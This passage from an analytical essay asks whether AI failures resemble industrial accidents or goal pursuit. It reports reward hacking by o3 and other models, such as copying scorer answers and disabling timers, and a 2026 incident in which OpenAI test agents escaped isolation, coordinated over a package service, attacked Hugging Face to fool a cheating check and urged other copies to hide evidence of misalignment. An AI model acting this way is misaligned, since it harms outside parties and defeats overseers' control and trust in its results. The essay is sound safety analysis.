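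The parallel suggests that a component with a wrong goal is more like a firm under commercial pressure than a stuck valve. *Unsafe at any AUC* discourages thinking about the component itself in this way, since it rejects questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and looks for risk in the interactions within real systems. It treats alignment as a property of components that is necessary for responsible design but does not establish that a system is safe. The hospital, for example, could run out of saline even with a well-aligned agent if a supplier went bankrupt. But this argument leaves open what a misaligned agent would do to the controls around it.

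The comparison with a firm also fails once the pressure is removed. Production pressure acts on people while they work, and if managers relieve it, employees can go back to inspecting properties or checking foam and seals. The pressure on the purchasing agent came from its score during training, so even if the hospital later stops caring about the year-end figures, the agent will go on holding back orders until somebody retrains or replaces it.

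## Do today's AI systems fail like industrial accidents or like agents with a wrong goal?

The purchasing agent pursues low reported cost with every order, but it is an invented example, and real AI systems may be much less consistent. If their errors differed randomly from one attempt to the next, they would have no wrong goal, and most of the differences between the agent and a stuck valve would not apply to them. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent the errors of several leading models were and concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained for.

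### A survey about intelligence and coherence

The study grew out of an idea that one of its researchers, Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023 as *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. People who fear a superintelligent AI often assume that a more intelligent system will pursue a single goal more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly undermine themselves.

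He tested this doubt by asking 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them together listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, which included how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed aim. Nobody ranked both qualities, and he did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models, the entities ranked as smarter within each group tended to be ranked as less coherent.

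Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and gave several reasons to distrust it. The scientists agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. People may also see incoherence in a smart creature only because they cannot follow its plans. And an entity could become less coherent while getting better at reaching its objectives, since its effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.3, effectiveness rises from 8 to 30.

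### Measuring how errors repeat

A survey records opinions about AI systems, so Hägele and colleagues turned to the systems' own errors. They gave a model the same question many times and compared its answers with the correct one. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around their own average. When error means the average squared distance from the correct answer, the two add up:

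error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a ward needs 100 boxes of gloves, and four programs each place the order four times from identical information.

| Program | Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| B | 70, 90, 70, 90 | 80 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 0.2 |
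| C | 60, 140, 60, 140 | 100 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1 |
| D | 99, 101, 99, 101 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Program A makes the same error every time, while program C makes a different error each time. Program D is almost exactly right but has the same error-incoherence as program C, because the measure describes how consistent the errors are, regardless of their size.

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Because multiple-choice letters can't be averaged, the researchers asked the leading models to estimate the probability that each option was correct, and used versions of the formula that work on probabilities. They collected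 at least 30 answers to every question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions and collected three answers with each set.

The models also attempted SWE-bench, a set of software problems in which automatic tests check the repaired program, and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

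In the last experiment, the researchers trained their own small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They wrote a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly stepping downhill, recorded 20,000 of its descents, and trained the networks to predict each next step. A network that learned this perfectly would itself be an optimizer, so the researchers could see whether, as the networks got larger, they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably, or the reverse.

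### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

Their most robust finding, which held for every model and task they measured, was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions usually take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question, split by whether the model reasoned for longer than its median. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent.

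That comparison controls for the difficulty of a question, but it can't show that reasoning longer makes a model erratic. Perhaps a short argument can support only one or two of the four options, while a longer one could lead to any of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. Hägele and colleagues did not test what causes the pattern.

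Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions but more incoherent on the hardest ones. Incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. In the small-network experiment, both kinds of error shrank as the networks grew, but bias shrank much faster, so larger networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

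Averaging several attempts made errors less incoherent, as the theory predicts. The researchers took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If program B averaged four independent orders, its variance would drop from 100 to 25 and its error from 500 to 425, so its error-incoherence would be about 0.06. Almost all the remaining error would come from its tendency to order too little. Averaging works on exam questions, but an AI that acts in the world usually can't repeat an action 32 times and average the results.

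Hägele and colleagues based their comparison with industrial accidents on these results. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The researchers qualified their conclusion by noting that bias has two sources. A model can depart from its training objective, and the objective can depart from what its makers wanted. They believed their own tasks had no meaningful gap between objective and intention, since a correct answer on an exam is simply correct. Where there is such a gap, more capable models will vary less and follow the objective more closely, so the flaw in the objective will cause most of the remaining error. The researchers therefore recommended putting relatively more research into reward hacking and badly specified goals.

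The purchasing agent meets this condition because its makers scored it on a figure that did not match their intention. If the study is right, cases like the maze program, which was scored correctly but still learned to seek green signs, are less likely. So even if we accept the study's conclusion, it covers only one of the two ways a component can acquire a wrong goal.

### What the measure cannot distinguish

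*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted soon afterwards on the forum LessWrong, argues that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, but the critic sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue harmful goals coherently. Program D illustrates the same point, because its orders are nearly perfect and a program could be that reliable in pursuit of almost any goal.

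The formula gives odd results when the outcome is a simple pass or fail, as it is for each automatic test in SWE-bench. If a pass counts as 1, a fail counts as 0, and *p* is the share of attempts that pass, then the bias squared is (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is 1 − *p*. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total error, is then just *p*. A test that the model passes in 27 of 30 attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and a test that it never passes has an error-incoherence of zero, even if its 30 failures came from 30 unrelated bugs.

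The same arithmetic makes a directed harm look incoherent if it happens only sometimes. If a program sabotaged its work in one attempt out of a hundred, always for the same purpose, its error-incoherence for sabotage would be 0.99.

Error-incoherence also depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose the purchasing agent faces the same situation many times, and half the time it holds back the order for ten days, while the other half it buys thinner gloves on time. The average delay is five days, the bias squared and the variance are both 25, and the error-incoherence is 0.5. If the outcome measured were instead the cost in the accounts, which is equally low either way, the agent would look perfectly consistent. Reaching the same end by different routes is a sign of a goal, but the formula can count the differences between routes as noise.

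The critic's other main objection concerns ability. The smallest networks in the optimizer experiment strayed from the path because they were too small to follow it. Their errors were consistent enough to count as bias, but nobody would call them misaligned, so the rapid fall in bias with size may be weak evidence about wrong goals. One of the researchers replied that a lack of ability could itself cause a tendency to behave in a particular way, and asked whether the critic really meant intention. That is a fair defence of the measure, which covers only outcomes. But the cause matters for predicting what larger models will do, because greater capability removes errors caused by inability and may make a wrong goal more dangerous.

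Some newer evidence supports the distinction, though no one seems to have repeated the whole study on later models. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated attempts by agents from 11 leading model families at tasks involving a sequence of tools. Successful attempts tended to use the same tools in much the same way across models. When a model succeeded on only some attempts at a task, its paths varied the most and it drifted gradually from the usual route, which resembles the hot mess. When a model failed every time, its paths varied less because it kept taking the wrong one. The paper attributes these consistent failures to a lack of capability, so consistency alone is weak evidence of a wrong goal.

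The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One of them wrote that the name "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They revised the paper and the blog post about it so that the term refers explicitly to errors. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the ICLR 2026 listing still uses "incoherence". They also toned down the blog post, which one of them admitted had been sloppy in parts. It now calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and it has a new passage on the limits of the method.

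But they defended the paper on other points. One researcher argued that a model with high variance and low bias would still be better to face, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and from one moment to another. He also rejected the complaint that the study assumes away scheming, arguing that a schemer's failures would count as bias because it consistently brings about an outcome its makers do not want. This is true of a schemer that acts while being measured, but one that behaved well in every test would make no errors there for the formula to divide into bias and variance.

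The two sides also disagree about extrapolation. The researcher pointed out that trends measured in small systems have often held in very capable ones too, and he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. That argument is stronger for the effect of long reasoning, which appeared in every experiment, than for the effect of size, where the trends ran in different directions.

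Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that models vary more on hard tasks but denies that organizations should therefore focus on preventing accidents instead of constraining wrong goals. Her main worry is what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model keeps passing its checks while its answers gradually move away from reality in one direction. Kinne founded a company that offers a method for detecting such drift, so her claims call for some caution. Hägele and colleagues' formula could in principle detect drift, since errors that all point the same way are bias, but they concede that their method requires well-defined targets. Without the right answers to compare with, drift could go unnoticed. For example, a hospital that checked its agent only against the accounts would find no error.

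### Not Perrow's kind of accident

Hägele and colleagues use "industrial accident", a term that suggests Perrow, for erratic behaviour by a single model. In their example, an AI that should be running a reactor reads poetry instead, so one component has stopped doing its job. Because no second failure interacts with this one, the case is closer to a component failure accident than to a system accident.

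System accidents do not depend on erratic behaviour. The operators at Three Mile Island were following their training when they cut back the pumps, and an AI that responded identically every time could easily contribute to an accident in the same way. Erratic models could cause some of the small failures that begin the accidents Perrow describes, but showing that models are erratic does not show that those failures would interact.

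### Models that keep gaming the test

Reward hacking offers a more direct test of whether models pursue unintended ends, because it occurs when a model can score well without doing the intended task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do, collected examples, mostly from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. METR had given o3 tasks in software development and AI research. In one, o3 had to write a fast routine, which the scoring program would time and compare with a known correct answer. o3's routine searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate.

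On a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30 percent. It occurred in 6 of 24 attempts on a task that asked for a fast routine, 12 of 28 on another, and 21 of 21 on a third, where o3 computed the answer in advance and stored it so that a script would appear to run very fast. METR's reviewers read the suspicious attempts themselves and thought they had probably missed some cases. Measured against what METR wanted, o3's behaviour on the third task was completely consistent, with an error-incoherence of zero.

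METR then checked whether o3 had misunderstood the task. The evaluators added one of four instructions to the third task's prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. Telling it to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and most responses still contained such a plan. When the prompt presented the work as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, 14 of 20 responses did. METR acknowledged that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that the model might have recognized this. In a separate check, the evaluators showed o3 its plan for the routine that copied the answer and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered no all ten times.

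Models released after the Hot Mess study behave similarly on some tasks. In *SpecBench* (2026), three coding models tried to speed up kernels, small programs that do heavy computation. They hacked the measure of success in roughly 70 to 84 percent of cases, with GPT-5.1-Codex at the low end and Claude Opus 4.5 at the high end. The gap between measured and real performance also widened as the models took more steps. The paper's likely explanation is that the first steps capture most of the honest improvements, so further search increasingly finds ways to raise only the measure.

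This seems to conflict with the finding that longer work makes errors more scattered, but a difference between the tasks could explain both results. Hägele and colleagues used targets they believed matched the intended goal, so their models had little to exploit and mostly made scattered errors. The kernel tasks used a measure that diverged from real performance, and extra steps gave the models more chances to find where it did. A purchasing agent scored on reported cost would face conditions like those of the kernel tasks.

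### A goal, a habit or a feature of the task?

Consistent cheating could still be a habit. METR noted that o3 receives no reward for its scores in an evaluation, so whatever makes it cheat there must have carried over from training. But its methods varied with what each task allowed, which suggests something more flexible than a habit. It altered timers, copied answers, replaced the scoring program and changed what "equal" meant. On the task with 12 hacks in 28 attempts, however, o3 often wrote code to read answers that it wrongly assumed were available. This looks like a habit from training, repeated where it could gain nothing, but we would also expect it from a model that pursued a high score and was mistaken about where the answers were.

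*Coding or Cheating* (2026), a newer study, bears on whether models persist when their usual methods fail. It began as a search for difficult programming tasks, which the researchers identified by how much the reward varied when a model repeated a task. When they read what leading models had done on these tasks, they found attempts at exploitation that escalated through three tiers. Models differed in whether, how often and how far they escalated, and some kept exploiting after recognizing that they were in a test environment. The escalation resembles the purchasing agent's move from late orders to thin gloves. The variation in reward is compatible with a constant aim, because an exploit that works on only some attempts would make the reward vary even if the model tried it every time.

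In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of text games that contained a hidden exploit, and they kept a record of earlier games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series. They often needed several games, some won and some lost, to find the exploit, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used it in this set-up. The slow discovery fits a model that is trying to win. The repetition is harder to interpret, because a model that sees a record of its own cheating might just continue the pattern.

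Hacking rates vary widely between tasks, which is a stronger reason to doubt that these models carry one wrong goal from task to task. Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84 percent of the time on the kernel tasks in *SpecBench* but never in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested models that use software tools and found exploit rates from zero to 13.9 percent. The two studies used different tasks and may have counted different things as hacking, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is very large. METR found a similar contrast within a single model, o3, which cheated in only 0.7 percent of attempts on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench. METR suggested that cheating was easier and more obvious to try on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, though it also mentioned that those tasks might be harder.

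There is therefore quite good evidence that these models pursue one end consistently within particular kinds of task, but poor evidence that they do so across them. But an agent that buys for one hospital does the same kind of task every day. If its score can be gamed the way the kernel measure could, its good behavior on other tasks would not help the wards.

The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made the model's capability nearly impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the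 time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR called none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. But the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

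## Was the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face a system accident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating METR documented in a separate evaluation. Commentators have called the intrusion a normal accident, a systems problem, a governance failure and a failure of alignment. There is evidence for several of these descriptions, because many things went wrong around the agents while the agents themselves kept working toward a goal OpenAI did not want.

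### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. In each task, an agent must use one specified weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data known as a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were not supposed to have internet access or communicate with agents on other tasks. But they shared an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents used this service to leave messages for one another and then, by exploiting previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet.

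Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to cybersecurity tests. Agents also broke into part of OpenAI's infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

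Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI has called the figure of 700 accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on Sol.

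### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be checked for cheating, so that they could fool the check. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which led them to expect an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag and to fail them if they had cheated. Hugging Face's investigators inferred something closer to an attempt to steal the answers, but they relied on the agents' actions, while METR could also read the agents' written reasoning.

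OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's account has limits. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in Sol's analysis and could not rule out that it was deliberately misleading.

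The agents' behaviour resembles the purchasing agent's. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a particular weakness, and according to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it used any other approach. The agents pursued a passing score instead. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning before carrying on.

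But "consistent, effective pursuit" of a wrong goal only partly describes the agents' behaviour. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that wants only its own passing score. Some stopped working on their tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. Agents got in one another's way, and a few read the messages, judged the attack unethical and declined to join. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the message board.

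However, METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in.

### Conditions that made it possible

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and without the instructions about staying within bounds that its public products give a model. It also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these evaluations.

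The shared package service made the isolation incomplete, and agents had begun to exploit this two months earlier. On May 8, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to online files it could not reach. It tried to get them through the package service, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later another agent left a note asking others for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own. By May 26 agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

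Training also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the program, and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on July 7, although the leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the message board. Hugging Face disclosed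 the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. It did not connect the attack to its agents until July 20.

Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. An agent that could not solve its task as intended had no legitimate options left, and some agents had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

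### Rival readings

The fullest argument for applying Perrow's term comes from the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The essay compares the intrusion to the Morris Worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 to gauge the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, the worm overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The foundation argues that complex technology inevitably fails and that societies should sometimes accept such accidents in order to learn from them. Perrow thought societies should abandon some technologies instead.

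The essay does not identify the failures that interacted at OpenAI, and it appeared nine days before OpenAI and METR published their reports. Its comparison also weakens its conclusion, because a university inquiry found that the student had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, and Perrow did not count accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes as system accidents.

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the intrusion a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He points out that the agents could alter the record of their own actions, and that ordinary monitoring of network traffic should have revealed what they were doing. He would therefore examine the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions, before the model's alignment.

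The evidence about altered records is mixed. METR found faked outputs in at least 96 transcripts, all apparently small tests. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both could be right if the transcripts and the logs are separate records. Haldar's claim about monitoring is better supported, since OpenAI concedes that it should have done more. But better monitoring would only have caught the agents earlier, much as a working monitor at the hospital would have revealed the late orders but not why the purchasing agent placed them late.

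In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the cybersecurity company Recorded Future blames the people in charge. It accepts that OpenAI may have had to remove the models' behavioural safeguards to test them, but says OpenAI should then have relied more heavily on strict isolation, resource limits and automatic shutdown. It denies both that the agents developed human-like intent and that the intrusion was "merely a harmless laboratory accident". It notes that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered were parts of failed attempts, but that the agents needed only a few successes. The many failed attempts suggest that the agents succeeded by searching rather than by coincidence.

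Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, prefers the term "industrial accident". He compares Hugging Face to a town downwind of a chemical plant because it had never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests. That lack of consent is a good reason for governments to take an interest, but it doesn't show what kind of accident this was, because a misaligned agent could harm strangers as easily as a leaking tank could.

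Experts also disagree about whether the agents went "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the computer security professor Alan Woodward says they did not, because they did what OpenAI asked, even though they cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. METR's later account of the instructions supports Hobbhahn's view.

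OpenAI attributes the intrusion partly to four patterns of misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and adopting goals from other agents. It also blames missing safeguards and its own failure to act on early warnings. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which sounds much like Perrow's description of a system accident. But two of the three events it lists are the models' persistence and their willingness to follow messages from other agents. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate, so these events were not chance failures like a stuck valve.

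### How well Perrow's definition fits

The intrusion was probably an accident in the looser sense, since a problem in one company's test spread to another company's production systems. By Perrow's strictest standard it was only an incident, because both companies kept running.

Several things had failed, and some of the failures interacted in ways nobody had planned. Broken training tasks led agents to probe the package service. Other agents saw the traces this left and learned that they were not alone, and training then rewarded some of the behaviour that followed.

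The scorer is an even better example. The published paper described a check that OpenAI's version of the test lacked. Neither this difference nor an agent reading the paper would normally cause harm, but together they led hundreds of agents to attack a company to learn about a check that their test did not have. This would have been very hard to foresee when designing the evaluation.

Other failures did not affect one another in this way. The missing monitors at OpenAI, the credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and the flaws in Hugging Face's software were separate weaknesses that the agents found while searching for a way through.

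Whether anybody anticipated the accident depends on how specific the warning has to be. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), a Surfing Complexity post by someone who works on reliability, concludes from the case that agents can behave in ways people would never have expected. But OpenAI had better warnings than the operators at Three Mile Island. The memo there predicted a mistake, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. They do not seem to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, and what some staff knew did not reach the leaders who handled the outage in July, a problem Perrow would have recognized.

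Tight coupling fits less well. A reactor core keeps producing heat after the operators shut it down, but OpenAI could stop an evaluation whenever it wanted, and it did pause some in early July. The first warning signs came two months before the attack. Events became tightly coupled only near the end. On July 11, hundreds of agents joined within hours of the first successful break-in, when nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening.

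The largest obstacle to calling the intrusion a system accident is that Perrow reserved the term for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. After the incident, OpenAI ran its current monitoring system on the agents' records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If a precaution OpenAI already used elsewhere would have prevented the accident, Perrow would probably have classed it with Bhopal and Fukushima, which he excluded. In OpenAI's defence, it had tested the isolation beforehand, and the flaws the agents used were unknown. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher quoted by Scientific American, called the testing "totally normal", though he also thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world.

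### A repair that did not hold

The removal test determines whether the harm would still have occurred without one of its conditions. OpenAI unintentionally came close to running this test in early July, when it rebuilt the package service, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to gain control of the service. The rebuild also erased the message board.

The evaluations resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents had established a new message board by a different method, as well as a second board, and had found another way to reach the internet. According to METR, the agent that started the main board did not know that others had begun using the other one about five hours earlier. We would expect components that pursue a goal to reach the same end by different methods, as the agents did twice in one day.

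OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks when the first message board existed, so its agents may simply have learned a habit of looking for messages in that service. Their later behaviour seems more flexible. When Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots, they looked for a way around this, and when agents came to believe a correct flag was not enough, they tried to deceive the scorer. But their persistence had limits. Most of the agents stopped running early on July 12, and after Hugging Face cut off the others' access the next day, some only waited or reported the loss to the board.

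The other conditions give varied results.

| Condition removed | Probable result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The particular flaws that agents used before July 5 | Little change, since agents found others | What happened after the repair |
| Communication among agents | A smaller attack | METR found that the group achieved things a single agent probably could not |
| Impossible tasks | Far fewer agents looking for ways to cheat | 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had solved |
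| Reduced safeguards | Over 100 times fewer attempts to compromise infrastructure, at best | Experiments that OpenAI ran afterwards |
| Missing monitoring | An alert more than a day before the break-in | Records that OpenAI rechecked afterwards |

Fixing individual flaws would therefore have done little, as we would expect if the model had a wrong goal. But a different harness and set of instructions would apparently have prevented most of the attempts, whereas the purchasing agent's goal does not depend on how the hospital words a request. In METR's earlier experiment, by contrast, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, while METR counted any plan to cheat. A model could stop attacking other systems and still look for easier ways to game its score.

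The comparison is also weak because OpenAI may have run the later experiments on a different model, having locked away the internal one after the incident. It described some of those experiments as preliminary.

### What is still unknown

The most important open question is how the agents acquired their goal. OpenAI says that rewards during training "may have contributed", but its agreement with METR excluded this question from the independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of behaviour. METR also could not run the internal model, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested how it behaves when one condition changes.

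OpenAI has also not published the exact prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR does not know why so many agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. If so, we can't tell whether they would have given up on Hugging Face after finding nothing useful about the scorer, or moved on to another target.

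Findings published since September concern the agents' incentives more than their inner workings. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of Fortune's October reporting, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent unable to solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Trying to cheat therefore carried no extra penalty, and Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour. The article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. This makes it more plausible that training produced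 the behaviour at OpenAI, but the experiment used a different model.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. The complaint also describes an agent that escaped its test environment on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours.

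If the figure of 80 is accurate, the "confluence" in July was less rare than OpenAI suggested. But we would expect frequent escapes under both explanations, so their frequency would not show which is right. It would help to know whether the agents in the other cases were trying to pass a test or finish an impossible task, as most of the agents in July were.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into real organizations during testing. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Mogull groups these cases with OpenAI's as having the "same shape". The cases were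 alike for the victims, but the models' goals may have been quite different.

Suppose testers tell a model to break into a practice company, and a wrong setting connects it to a real one. If the model has no way to tell the difference, it is pursuing its assigned goal against the wrong target. As with the Mars Polar Lander's software, correct information would prevent the harm. This would not be misaligned optimization, but it could be a component failure accident, or a system accident if several settings had combined in a way nobody expected.

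The reasoning of OpenAI's agents shows that many knew Hugging Face was a real company outside their task, but they attacked it anyway.

The word "misconfigured" does not establish that Anthropic's models were mistaken about their targets, however. A model might come across real customers' data, realize that the target was not part of the exercise, and continue anyway to complete the assignment. The wrong setting would then explain how the model reached the company, and an unintended goal would explain why it did not stop. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the models' reasoning from when they first saw evidence that the target was real. The same question arises for Meta, one of whose models reached another company's systems through a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm. Woodward's description of an AI that "was asked to do something, and it did it" would fit a model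 that never saw such evidence much better than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

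## What would the answer change in how AI systems are made safe?

Correcting a wrong setting may be enough if the setting misled an AI model about whom it was attacking, but not if the model knew. The remedy therefore depends on whether the harm came from interacting failures or from a component pursuing a wrong goal. Some remedies help in both cases, though often for different reasons.

### Perrow's remedies

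In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow argued that some systems could do so much damage that societies should give them up, shrink them, or redesign them to be more loosely coupled and more linear.

Loosening the coupling puts time or distance between parts. For example, Perrow saw no engineering need to store spent nuclear fuel on top of a power plant, where a malfunction could set it off. He also took some comfort from the year 2000 date change, which made cash machines, credit card systems and power plants fail in various places. The failures stayed separate, which showed the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

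A month's reserve of saline would loosen the coupling between the hospital's orders and its wards, if someone other than the purchasing agent controlled it. Loose coupling also means having several ways to get something done, and an agent can use those alternatives too. A hospital with five suppliers and three budgets can more easily replace a supplier that fails, but its agent also has more places to move costs.

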